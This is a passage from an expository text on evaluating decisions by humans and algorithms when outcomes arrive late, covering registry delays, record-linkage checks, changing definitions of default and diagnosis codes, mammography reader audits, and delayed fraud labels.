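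Registries can be slow to record outcomes. Brenner, Heisser and Hoffmeister (2025), in *Looking at randomized trials with the critical eyes of epidemiologists*, cite a median of 600 to 700 days between the diagnosis of a bowel cancer and its registration in Europe. This differs from censoring, because the cancer has already happened and only the record is late. They argue that the delay distorted the results of NordICC, a trial of inviting people to have a colonoscopy. Screening found many cancers in the invited group at the start, while more of the control group's cancers came late in the follow-up and might not have reached the registry in time. They calculate that, with a two-year delay, the true reduction in ten-year cancer risk would be 0.44 percentage points instead of the reported 0.22. The trial did not report when its follow-up closed, so the doubling is a conjecture, but a later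 search of the same registries could test it. The trial's analysis also left out the Dutch participants because of confidentiality rules.

The algorithm's output may be the hardest data to get. In the British study, the AI ran on a cloud service that received mammograms without the women's names, and the national screening software could not automatically store its results. To link the results to a cancer registry, someone has to keep both them and the key that connects them to the women. If a vendor deletes the results or refuses to share them, researchers can learn from the registry who developed cancer but not what the AI recommended. The families suing UnitedHealth waited 28 months for a court to order the release of documents about its algorithm.

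The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in March 2025, should shorten some of these waits. Under the rules as adopted, most of its provisions on research use apply from March 2029. A national body will then normally have three months to decide on a complete application, and the data holders another three months to supply the data. Permitted purposes include testing and evaluating algorithms. The national bodies may charge fees, and people may opt out. The regulation covers only health data, so it won't help studies of courts or lenders, and it won't reduce the time it takes to register a cancer.

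### Checking a sample of links

Published studies often give readers too little information to judge the links. *Use of population-based cancer registry data to evaluate organized breast cancer screening* reviewed 26 European studies and found that they reported their linkage procedures inconsistently and defined interval cancers in different ways. Under RECORD, a 2015 checklist for research with routine health data, authors should already describe how they linked records and evaluated the quality of the links.

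Researchers can estimate the missing error rates from a validation sample if they check it against evidence that the linkage did not use. In the screening example, they can easily look for false matches by comparing all 120 recorded interval cancers with the women's hospital notes.

Missed matches are harder to measure. If the search overlooks ten interval cancers, only about one in 10,000 of the women without a link has an interval cancer, so a random check of 1,000 of them would probably find none. Starting from known cases works better. Suppose a few hospitals keep their own lists of interval cancers, and the registry search finds 90 of the 100 women listed. The true success rate is then probably between 84% and 96%. If the study counted 90 genuine interval cancers, the real number is between about 94 and 107, and the sensitivity is between 74% and 76%. These estimates hold only if the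 listed women are about as easy to match as other women with interval cancers.

Human judgment is a weaker standard than an independent identifier. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had two people review each of 62,000 pairs of records from Indiana, and a third settle the 3.9% on which they disagreed. But reviewers can agree and still be wrong, and the Ministry of Justice does not treat labels assigned by reviewers as the truth. *Using linkage to assess coverage of population estimates* (Plachta, 2024) describes how the UK's statistics office let its reviewers mark a link as uncertain and then reported a range for the accuracy instead of a single figure.

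The sample also has to be large enough to compare groups. Barboi and colleagues found that their algorithm detected between 70% and 97% of true matches, depending on the database and the people's ages, so matching can be poor in some groups even when the overall average is high. In a trial, the people checking the links should not know which group a participant was in. Detecting a difference between linkage rates of 95% and 85% would take about 140 known cancers in each group. Neither group in MASAI had that many interval cancers, so a trial of that size would also have to check cancers found at screening, which may be easier to link.

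## Changes in what counts as the outcome during follow-up

Even if a lender matches every record to the right borrower, its default rate can be misleading, because the meaning of "default" may change during follow-up. Legislators can change the definition, or a new coding system can classify the same events differently. The authorities may also look harder for the event, or a shock such as a pandemic may make it a poor measure of whether the original decision was sound. Any of these changes can raise or lower the error rate even if the algorithm and its reviewers decide exactly as before.

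### An error rate that seems to halve

Suppose an algorithm recommends loans and a team of officers reviews them. The team approves 1,000 loans in January 2024 and another 1,000 in January 2025, and the lender follows each loan for 12 months. In 2024 the lender counts a loan as a default once it is 60 days past due. On 1 January 2025 it raises the threshold to 120 days.

| | Approved January 2024 | Approved January 2025 |
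|---|---|---|
| Loans that reached 60 days past due | 80 | 84 |
| Loans that reached 120 days past due | 40 | 42 |
| Default rate the lender reports | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Default rate with 60 days in both years | 8.0% | 8.4% |
| Default rate with 120 days in both years | 4.0% | 4.2% |

The reported rate nearly halves, but under either fixed definition it rises slightly, by an amount that chance could easily produce. A manager might wrongly credit the officers with the reported fall. That fall, from 80 defaults to 42, is more than three times what chance would typically produce, but a significance test can't distinguish better lending from a narrower definition.

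Loans approved in July 2024 would be even harder to interpret, because about six months of their follow-up falls under each definition. A borrower who fell 60 days behind would count as a default in November but not in February. A team whose borrowers got into trouble early would therefore look worse than one whose borrowers got into trouble later.

### From 180 days to 90

The EU's 90-day rule for default used to let national regulators allow 180 days for some loans secured on property and for lending to public bodies. Greece made the longer limit compulsory for home loans in August 2007, and UK banks could apply to use it from January 2008. By 2017 only some UK banks and one French bank with a British parent still made much use of it, according to the EBA's *Report on the use of the 180 days past due criterion* (2017).

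The EBA asked those banks what would happen if they moved to 90 days. On average, 1.16% of the lending concerned was already in default, and another 0.23% was between 90 and 180 days late. The move would therefore raise the share in default by about a fifth, to 1.39%, with no new missed payments. The banks expected their estimates of the probability of default to rise much more, by 43.5% on average, with a range from zero to 116%. One likely reason is that a loan spends only three months between 90 and 180 days late but can stay in default for years, so few of the loans that pass through that stage are in it on any given date.

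The extra defaults would also be milder. Many of these borrowers would catch up on their payments, and the banks expected to lower their estimates of the loss on a defaulted loan by 9.6% on average. The EBA considers its estimates of the overall impact upper limits, partly because some borrowers pay late out of habit and would pay sooner if they knew the rule had changed.

The EBA recommended ending the option after 2019, and legislators have since removed it from EU law. S&P Global reported that when the British bank Lloyds cut the threshold for its mortgages from 180 days to 90, more of them fell into the categories for deteriorating loans, although the bank said their underlying quality had improved. Lloyds changed its treatment of some interest-only mortgages at the same time, so the published figures don't isolate the effect of the 90-day rule.

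### The amendments of 2026

The latest changes, in the EBA's *Guidelines on amending Guidelines on the application of the definition of default* of 7 May 2026, apply from 19 October 2026.

| Rule | Before | From 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring: how late any single invoice can be before the customer loses an exemption from default | 30 days | 90 days |
| Guidance on the old 180-day option | Still in the text | Deleted |
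| Loss from easing a struggling borrower's terms that triggers default | More than 1% | More than 1% (the EBA considered 5%) |
| Minimum time in default after such a change of terms | One year | One year (the EBA considered three to six months) |
| Special rule for general payment holidays | None | None |

In factoring, a bank buys a company's unpaid invoices and collects from the company's customers. Suppose a customer receives an invoice every week and always pays 45 days late. Some amount is overdue every day, so the bank's count of days past due keeps rising even though no single invoice is more than 45 days late. If the overdue amount is large enough to count, the customer would have been in default after 90 days under the old rule, but is not under the new one. The EBA made the change because, on average, 98% of defaults in this kind of factoring ended in recovery or full repayment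 between 2021 and 2023.

The 1% limit matters most for payment holidays. A one-year holiday from interest on a loan at 4% costs the bank about 4% of the loan's value. If the bank grants the holiday because the borrower is in financial difficulty, the loan counts as in default. Under a 5% limit, it would not have counted unless the bank had other reasons to doubt repayment, so default rates could have fallen across Europe with no change in who was borrowing.

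### New codes for the same heart attacks

On 1 October 2015, US hospitals and doctors switched from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) to the tenth (ICD-10). The number of codes rose from 14,567 to 71,486, and only 5% of the old codes had a one-to-one equivalent. In *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020) examined insurance claims for more than 18 million people from 2010 to 2017. They fitted one trend to the months before the switch and another to the months after it, then measured the jump between them.

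In the categories the US health department uses to share money among insurers, heart attacks jumped by 131.5%, from 0.88 per 10,000 people a month. Diabetes with chronic complications jumped by 92.4%, while diabetes without complications fell by 19.1%.

The department had begun to count a common, often less severe type of heart attack in its heart attack category. A second classification system that already included this type showed no meaningful change. The age and sex of the insured population barely changed, and broad groups such as diseases of the circulatory system showed no large jump, so people had not suddenly become ill. For diabetes, the new codes combine the disease and its complication in one entry, such as diabetes with low blood sugar, which doctors previously recorded as two conditions.

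Suppose a hospital uses an algorithm to decide which patients with chest pain can go home, and counts a heart attack within 12 months as a miss. Patients sent home on 1 April 2015 would have six months of follow-up under each set of codes. If the hospital used the department's categories and its misses rose in line with the national figures, it would record about 66% more misses than for similar patients a year earlier.

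*Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition on trauma hospitalization trends* found that, among young adults in 12 states, recorded hospital stays for brain injuries and firearm injuries rose after the switch, while some other rates fell. Evaluators who judge child protection decisions by hospital injuries, as in the Colorado trial, would face the same problem if the coding system changed during their follow-up.

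### Looking harder for reoffending

Recorded reoffending can rise because officials get better at finding it. In England and Wales, the official statistics switched their source for adult prison releases from a prison database to the probation service's case records, starting with people released in October 2015. The Ministry of Justice's *How the measure of proven reoffending has changed* (2017) estimates that this raised the reoffending rate by about 0.5 percentage points, or about 600 more recorded reoffenders in a quarterly group of about 120,000 adults.

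Most of the increase was among people who had served less than 12 months. The ministry suggests two possible reasons: the new source tracks people better, and the government introduced compulsory supervision for this group in February 2015. A supervised person is in regular contact with a probation officer, who may notice offences that would otherwise go unrecorded. The ministry had not established the cause when it published the estimate, so some of the 0.5 points could be a real change in behaviour.

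A screening programme can create the same effect by offering more scans. In the Johns Hopkins study, additional MRI scans revealed half of the interval cancers. If a hospital began offering those scans halfway through an evaluation, its radiologists would seem to miss more cancers even if they read mammograms as well as before.

### Payment holidays that hid missed payments

During the pandemic, the US government paused payments on federal student loans. According to Fox Business' *US household debt hits a new record, NY Fed finds*, credit bureaus received no reports of missed payments on these loans from the second quarter of 2020 to the fourth quarter of 2024. For part of that time borrowers had no payments due, and for the rest any payments they missed did not appear on their credit records.

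The New York Fed, the regional central bank that tracks US household debt, publishes the share of student debt that became at least 90 days late over the previous year:

| Year ending | Student debt that became at least 90 days late |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 0.70% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 12.88% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 16.19% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 7.83% |

The rate in late 2025 was 23 times the rate a year earlier, mainly because lenders had started reporting again. It then halved as the backlog dropped out of the one-year total. The drop does not mean borrowers were repaying their debts. Farrington (2026), in *New York Fed*, reports that the rate fell slightly further in the third quarter of 2026, to 7.72%, while the share of all student debt at least 90 days late rose to 10.9%, from 9.4% a year earlier.

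This can distort judgments about other loans. Suppose a car lender counts an approval as a mistake if the borrower falls 90 days behind on any debt within 24 months. For loans approved in January 2023, the window closes before missed student loan payments reappear on credit reports. For loans approved in January 2024, the window includes most of the newly reported delinquencies. The second set of approvals would look much worse, mostly because of when reporting resumed, even if the lender had approved the same kinds of people and they kept up their car payments equally well.

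European banks had special guidelines on Covid payment holidays until 31 March 2021. After natural disasters led several countries to introduce new payment holidays in late 2024, the European Banking Authority considered a permanent rule but decided against it, because any country could then suspend the common definition of default in a crisis. Banks still have some discretion, since they must judge whether each borrower is in financial difficulty.

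### Holding the definition still

The simplest protection is to write down the outcome definition before follow-up begins and apply it unchanged to every case. The definition should specify the event, the list of codes, the data source and any allowance for late reports. This would have prevented the false halving in the loan example. But a fixed definition can become impossible to apply. After October 2015, new US records no longer contained ICD-9 codes, so a study that had defined its outcome by those codes had to translate them to ICD-10.

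Evaluators should therefore also keep the raw events. A lender that stores every due date and payment, rather than only a yes-or-no label, can later work out defaults at 60, 90, 120 or 180 days. The Ministry of Justice used its underlying records to recalculate reoffending back to 2005 when it changed how it groups offenders. It did not remove the October 2015 break this way, and it still warns users in its current guide to be careful when comparing figures across that date.

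Raw records can't restore events that nobody recorded, such as student loan payments that lenders did not report. They also reflect how people behaved under the old rule. If a bank recalculates its 2015 defaults at 90 days, it will count some borrowers who would have paid in time under a 90-day rule but were in no hurry because they faced no consequences until day 180. Judgments are even harder to reconstruct because the rule can influence them. For example, a bank may refuse to ease a borrower's terms if doing so would trigger default.

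Another remedy is to code an overlap period both ways. The ministry did this for the year to March 2015:

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who reoffended | 24.3% | 28.9% |
| Children who reoffended | 37.9% | 42.6% |

The old method counted each person once a year. The new one forms a separate group every three months and adds the four together, so a prolific offender can appear up to four times. This added 71,551 adult entries, and 57% of them were followed by a reoffence, which raised the average. The comparison gives a national conversion of 4.6 points, but it would be wrong to add that to the rate of a judge who releases mostly first-time defendants, because few of them would appear more than once.

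An overlap period also has to exist, and the move to ICD-10 left almost none, with 99.8% of diagnoses using the new codes in the first month. To create an overlap, researchers would have needed coders to process the same patient notes twice. The method that Ellis and colleagues used takes less work, but it can't separate a coding change from anything else that happened in the same month. Leaving out the first month helps only with temporary disruption. In Kentucky, according to *Interrupted time series design*, the share of injury records that gave an external cause dropped in October 2015 and recovered in November, but the new codes were permanent.

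Comparing groups within the same calendar period often works best, because a change in definition then affects both groups. Suppose the lender in the first example also had 1,000 loans a year that no officer reviewed, and the reported default rate for those loans fell from 10.0% to 5.2%. Reviewed loans would have about a fifth fewer defaults than unreviewed ones in both years, even though the definition changed.

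That holds only if the change affects both groups alike. Suppose the officers phone late borrowers and help many of them catch up, so that only 30 of the 84 late loans from January 2025 reach 120 days. Reviewed loans would then have 20% fewer defaults than unreviewed ones at the 60-day limit, but 42% fewer at the 120-day limit. Both figures are correct, because the officers did more to prevent long arrears than short ones. Similarly, the return of student loan reporting would distort a comparison between two car lenders if one had many more customers with student debt.

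Adjusting for credit scores may not help, because the scores can change too. From the first quarter of 2026, the New York Fed's *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026) uses a different company's score than earlier editions did. It also attributes most of a $74 billion fall in mortgage balances to a reporting gap while loans moved between the companies that collect payments.

### Yesterday's definition or today's

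There are good arguments for judging a decision by the definition in force at the time. A British loan officer whose bank used the 180-day limit had no reason to avoid borrowers who would fall 120 days behind and then catch up. The bank's algorithm would also have been trained on 180-day defaults. Counting those approvals as errors after a move to 90 days would judge the officer and the algorithm by a limit the bank wasn't using when it approved the loans.

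Someone deciding whether to keep using the algorithm has more reason to prefer today's definition, because future loans will be judged by it. Banking regulators take this approach to models. The EBA says banks would have to recalibrate their models after any change in the definition, because models built on defaults under the old definition would no longer represent defaults under the new one.

A new definition may also correct a mistake. Suppose that in February 2026 an officer approved the factoring customer who always pays 45 days late. By summer the customer was in default, and the approval looked wrong. The EBA now regards such defaults as misclassifications, so it would be odd to keep counting the approval as an error just because the old rule applied in February.

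But the latest definition of default isn't always the best measure of a lending decision. The EBA treats any concession to a struggling borrower that costs the lender more than 1% as a default, even if most such borrowers later recover. That makes sense for a regulator that wants banks to recognise losses early and hold enough capital. A lender asking whether it should have made the loan may care more about how much money it eventually got back. That measure needs no threshold for lateness, though the lender has to wait until the loan is repaid or collection efforts end.

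I would use the definition in force at the time to appraise an officer, and today's to decide what to do next.

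## How feedback delay limits learning about reviewers

An outcome can take years to arrive even when the definitions are correct and the links are perfect. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year, the minimum for readers in England. At the rate in MASAI's control group, 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, about nine of those women would later have an interval cancer. If a review panel finds a fifth of those cancers visible on the original image, the radiologist has about two visible misses a year, and the last of them may not be discovered for two or three years.

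### How long a weak reader goes unnoticed

The table shows how many years of readings a manager would need for an 80% chance of detecting a weak reader at the usual 5% significance level, assuming that the panel makes no mistakes and the typical rate is known exactly.

| Reader's visible misses | Number a year | Years of reading needed, counting only visible misses | Years needed, counting all interval cancers |
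|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the typical number | 2.6 | 22 | over 90 |
| Twice | 3.5 | 6 to 7 | 24 |
| Three times | 5.3 | 2 | 7 |

The manager must then wait for the last interval cancers to appear, so a reader with twice the typical number of visible misses could work for about nine years before the evidence was clear. Without a panel to identify the visible misses, the evidence might not become clear before the reader retired.

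A programme that acts sooner will wrongly suspect some readers. Suppose it has 700 readers, of whom 35 miss twice as many visible cancers as the rest. If it flags everyone with five or more visible misses from one year's reading, it will flag about 10 of the 35 weak readers and 22 of the others. Double reading makes weak readers even harder to identify, because an interval cancer counts against both readers.

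Errors in reviewing an algorithm's output can be rarer still. Among 24,427 mammograms in the Johns Hopkins study, readers failed to recall three women whose cancers the AI had marked. At that rate, a radiologist reading 5,000 mammograms a year would dismiss a correct mark about once every 20 months.

Managers can judge a mammogram reader's recall rate much faster than the number of cancers the reader finds. Burnside, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*, calculated how many mammograms it takes to be 95% confident that an average US reader meets a minimum standard. It takes 120 for the recall rate and 2,770 for the number of cancers found. An English reader reads 2,770 in about seven months, but a US reader at the average volume of 1,777 a year needs about 19 months, and one at the legal minimum of 480 a year needs almost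 six years. A reader only slightly above the standard would need far more mammograms.

Burnside and colleagues also followed four radiologists for three years. Two had a year in which their detection rate fell below the minimum standard, although all four clearly met it over the three years combined. A manager who looked at single years might have sent two competent radiologists for retraining.

### A team that no longer exists

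Pooling more years of data makes a result more precise but less current. If a manager collects six and a half years of mammograms and waits three more for interval cancers to appear, the average mammogram in the assessment is about six years old. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, only about half of those who worked there six years ago remain.

Reviewers' work also changes during the delay. *Value of audits in breast cancer screening quality assurance programmes* (Geertse, Holland and colleagues, 2015) studied four rounds of audits in the Netherlands between 1996 and 2013. Between 2008 and 2010, the programme switched from film to digital images and cut the number of reading units from 29 to 17. Around the same time, it stopped letting second readers see the first reader's verdict and made it standard to take two views of each breast. Any change in the results across those years could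 be due to the readers, the equipment or the rules.

Software updates cause the same problem more often. If a vendor replaces its model every year, a manager judging how well a radiologist works with one version will have only a year of evidence, or about two visible misses.

One advantage models have over people is that evaluators can run a new version on old mammograms whose outcomes they already know. This takes days and gives an early warning if the new version does worse. It doesn't show whether radiologists would accept the new version's marks, and it will overstate the version's performance if the vendor trained it on the same images. A programme could also keep the old version running on a random share of cases after an update, so that both versions are used with the same patient population, readers and equipment.

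### What reviewers learn from the women they recall

A radiologist can learn from a single missed cancer by re-examining the old image, without waiting for a statistically clear pattern. The quickest feedback comes from women the radiologist recalls, since further tests soon show whether they have cancer. But in many US clinics, a different radiologist does those tests.

In *Effect of Radiologists' Diagnostic Work-up Volume on Interpretive Performance*, Buist and colleagues (2014) examined whether radiologists who do more diagnostic work-ups on patients they recalled themselves read mammograms more accurately. They linked 651,671 mammograms, read by 96 US radiologists between 2002 and 2006, to cancer registries. Radiologists who did more of these work-ups had higher sensitivity and found more cancers, but also raised more false alarms. Those who did 25 or fewer a year recalled 17.4 women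 for each cancer found, compared with 24.6 for those who did more than 50. Buist nevertheless recommended at least 50 a year, according to the Group Health Research Institute, where she worked.

The radiologists may not have learned anything. Recalling more women tends to raise both sensitivity and false alarms, even if the radiologist is no better at telling cancer from harmless tissue. Radiologists who choose to do more follow-up may also differ in other ways. If feedback did cause the difference, its effect is surprising, because most recalled women turn out to be healthy, and one might expect seeing this to make radiologists recall fewer. A radiologist who follows up only recalled women still learns nothing about cancers in the women they cleared.

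Trials of feedback in medicine are more encouraging, though most concern other tasks. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026) reviews 292 randomised trials in which researchers measured health professionals' work and told them the results. The share of cases handled as recommended rose by a median of 2.7 percentage points and a weighted mean of 6.2. Feedback seemed to work better when it covered the individual instead of the team and came with a plan for improvement. Unexpectedly, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects.

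Nearly half of these trials covered prescribing, and about a third covered ordering tests. A doctor who learns that they prescribe too many antibiotics knows what to change and can see the effect within weeks, while a radiologist who learns that they missed two faint shadows three years ago has less information to act on.

### What managers learned from Dutch audits

In the Dutch programme, an outside team audits each reading unit every three years. It compares the unit's figures with national targets, then goes through old mammograms, including those of women who later had an interval cancer, with the unit's radiologists.

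| Audits | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 | Interval cancers per 1,000 | Interval cancers classed as missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 0.66% | 3.3 | 1.9 | 28.4% |
| 2001–2005 | 1.07% | 4.5 | 2.0 | 21.9% |
| 2003–2007 | 1.22% | 4.8 | 2.0 | 24.5% |
| 2010–2013 | 1.58% | 5.4 | 2.1 | 25.8% |

The radiologists followed the auditors' advice to recall more women, and they found more cancers. But the share of interval cancers that the panel classed as missed did not fall significantly. Multiplying the last two columns gives about 0.54 missed interval cancers per 1,000 women in both the first and last rounds. Sensitivity rose from about 65% to 72%, but only because screening found more cancers, some of which may have been harmless.

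The figures suggest that auditors can change a recall rate, which everyone can see within months, much more easily than they can reduce the number of visible misses. I would not conclude that the audits failed, because readers might have missed more without them. The panel's standards may also have risen along with the readers', and its members knew that every woman in this part of the review had developed cancer. In her doctoral thesis, *From training to audit*, Geertse (2026) accepts that nobody can separate the effect of the audits from everything else that changed.

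The evidence on misses was also poor for much of this period. From 2004 to 2013 the programme could not link its records to the cancer registry, so units had to collect reports of interval cancers from hospitals and family doctors. Geertse and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of these cancers were missing from the data.

Other countries also rely mostly on measures that are available quickly. *Audit feedback on reading performance of screening mammograms* (Hofvind, Bennett and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 17 screening programmes in 14 countries. Fourteen of the programmes gave readers feedback, commonly once a year. The feedback typically covered how many mammograms a reader had read, how many women they had recalled and how many cancers screening had found. A reader could do well on all three measures and still miss cancers that were visible on the mammograms.

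### Recent cases that look safe

Algorithms learn from labels, which are the recorded outcomes of past cases. If labels arrive late, the newest cases look safer than they are. Suppose 1% of a bank's card payments are fraudulent every month, and customers report 40% of frauds within one month, 80% within two and all within three. If the bank counts every unreported payment as genuine, the fraud rate appears to be 1% for payments made three months ago, 0.8% for two months ago and 0.4% for last month.

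A model trained on these labels will learn to treat new patterns as safe. Suppose a scam began last month and 5% of payments to certain shops are fraudulent, but only 2% have been labeled as fraud. The other 3% enter the training data as examples of genuine payments.

The bank could leave out the last three months, but then its model would have no data on the scam. Or it could divide the observed rate by the share of frauds that customers have normally reported by that point. For the scam, this gives the correct rate of 5% (2% / 40%). But if victims of the new scam take longer to notice and report only 20% of cases in the first month, the bank will observe a rate of 1% and correct it to 2.5%, half the true rate.

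A radiologist who started last year can look better than a longer-serving colleague for the same reason.

### Automation based on settled audits

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes a rule for deciding when a bank may let a model act without a human check. The model gives each payment a score. The bank wants to approve low-scoring payments automatically, block high-scoring ones and send the rest to analysts. The procedure for automatic approval is:

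1. Choose a random share of all payments for an analyst to check, including some that the model would approve.
2. Use only audits old enough for the true answer to have arrived.
3. From those audits, calculate a cautious upper estimate, U, of the share of approved payments that are fraudulent.
4. Add an allowance for any rise in fraud since then. This is L, the fastest rise the bank considers possible, multiplied by the average age of the audits.
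5. Approve payments automatically only if the total is no more than α, a limit set in advance:

U + L × age ≤ α

The random choice matters because analysts normally check only suspicious payments, which reveal little about the ones the model would approve. The allowance is necessary because the bank can't use old labels to prove that a model is safe today. Deng proves this by imagining two worlds with identical records up to now. The payments the model approves today are all genuine in one world and all fraudulent in the other. The bank can't tell from its records which world it is in, so it has to assume some limit on how fast fraud can change.

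Deng tested the rule on public data by simulating the audits and delays. In one example with online payments, the bank had 6,643 settled audits with an average age of 15 days, of which 85 (1.28%) had found fraud. The upper estimate was 1.906%, just below the 2% limit. With no allowance for change, the model could approve 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments. Analysts handled the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones. Of the approved payments, 41 (1.48%) were fraudulent.

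The bank could not have used that cut-off if it had thought that fraud among such payments could have risen by even 0.1 percentage points since the audits. Across the whole test on online payments, the model handled 84.4% of payments with no allowance for change in the risk. Allowing for a rise of 1% of the limit each day cut this share to 53.0%, and allowing for 5% a day cut it to zero.

More audits provide better evidence but take up more of the analysts' time. With a three-day delay, people had to check 27.0% of online payments when the bank audited 5% of them, 23.2% when it audited 10%, and 37.6% when it audited 30%. The share was higher at 5% than at 10% because the bank had too little evidence to justify much automation, and it was highest at 30% because most of the checks were audits.

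These are simulations with no real analysts, and the rule limits the number of errors but not the money lost. The reasoning still helps show why long delays are so damaging. If a screening programme applied the rule to mammograms that AI cleared without a radiologist, the registry would supply outcomes for all the women, so the programme would not need a random sample. But if it waited two years for interval cancers and pooled a year of results, its evidence would be 29.5 months old on average. If the miss rate could rise by more than 3.4% of the limit each month, the allowance for that rise would exceed the limit by itself, and no number of mammograms would justify the automation.

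### Do test scores predict real performance?

A test set is a collection of old mammograms whose outcomes are known. In the British scheme, PERFORMS, readers examine 60 difficult cases, about a third of them cancers, and get their results as soon as they finish. The scheme can therefore test readers before they start work.

In *The relationship between mammography readers' real-life performance and performance in a test-set*, Chen, James and colleagues (2020) compared the test scores of 452 mammography readers in England with three years of their real work. The correlation was 0.18 for cancers found and 0.15 for recalls. Test scores therefore account for only about 3% of the variation in how many cancers readers find, although Chen, James and colleagues describe the correlations as strong.

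The correlation is weak partly because the real detection rates are noisy. Readers could join the study with as few as 4,500 mammograms, enough to find about 35 cancers. At that volume, chance alone would make their detection rates vary by about 1.3 per 1,000, and the actual variation was 1.55. Even a perfect test of skill could therefore correlate with those rates at only about 0.5.

The test was somewhat better at picking out poor performers. The 56 readers who scored unusually badly at least once found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the others. That difference is too small to judge an individual reader by. In a random pair with one reader from each group, the reader from the low-scoring group would have the lower real detection rate only about 63% of the time.

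The make-up of a test set also affects how well it predicts performance in real work. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance*, gave 83 US radiologists sets of about 110 mammograms. Test performance had a correlation of 0.46 with sensitivity in real work when a set had 15 cancers, many of them hard to see, but close to zero when it had 30. Radiologists may read differently when they expect a cancer in every few images.

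Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, studied how 41 Australian readers performed after taking a test. Those with higher sensitivity on the test tended to improve more in real work. The median detection rate for all 41 readers rose from 5.5 to 6.2 per 1,000, which was not quite statistically significant. The 28 who improved had started with a low rate and the 13 who got worse had started with a high one, as would happen if many of the early rates were due to luck.

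### Other ways to get an answer sooner

| Method | Time to a result | What it fails to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | Same day | How someone reads when cancer is rare and the decision affects a patient |
| Random second review | Days or weeks | Errors that both reviewers make |
| Planted known cases | About a year | Performance on today's patients and equipment |
| Rolling estimate of real outcomes | The follow-up period, plus the years pooled | Recent changes |

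Random second reviews work well when errors are common, as with refused benefits, but badly for missed cancers. A random sample of 500 mammograms that readers had cleared would include about one future interval cancer, and it probably would not be visible on the mammogram. Second reviews are more useful for finding needless recalls. In the last round of Dutch audits, auditors reviewed 701 recalled cases and would not have recalled 119 of the women, none of whom had cancer within a year.

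Double reading provides a second opinion on every mammogram. English records include cancers that the first reader missed and the second caught. Managers can count these without waiting for interval cancers to appear. If AI replaces one of the readers, as the EDITH trial is testing, the count will depend on which cancers the software can detect.

Planting known cases means slipping old mammograms into a reader's normal work without saying which they are. A manager would need about 52 planted cancers, or one a week for a year, to have an 80% chance of telling a reader who catches 70% of them from a typical one who catches 85%. But an English reader finds only about 39 real cancers in 5,000 mammograms, so the planted ones would more than double the number they see, which might make them more alert. Courts can't use this method to test decisions to detain, because nobody knows what past detainees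 would have done if released.

A rolling estimate pools real outcomes from a recent period, such as the latest three years, and drops the oldest year when a new one is complete. England's screening programme calculates each reader's detection rate this way. An estimate based on interval cancers would react very slowly. If a reader's misses doubled in January 2026 and follow-up took three years, the estimate would be a third higher at the start of 2030 and would not show the full doubling until 2032.

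Managers can combine test sets with audits of real work. At a workshop held by the US National Academies, one participant suggested using audits to assess specificity, and test sets to assess sensitivity because American radiologists see so few cancers. Burnside and colleagues suggest auditing real work first, then testing anyone who seems to be doing badly.

Late outcomes can still be used to check whether the faster methods work, because that check needs results for a group rather than for each reader. The 56 English readers who failed a test together read at least 280,000 mammograms a year. At typical rates, about 99 of the women screened would have an interval cancer that was visible on the original image. If these readers missed 50% more, the number would be about 148, a difference about five times what chance would typically produce. One year of reading and three years of follow-up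 would therefore show whether failing the test predicts missed cancers, although it would take 22 years of reading to establish that any one of these readers misses more.
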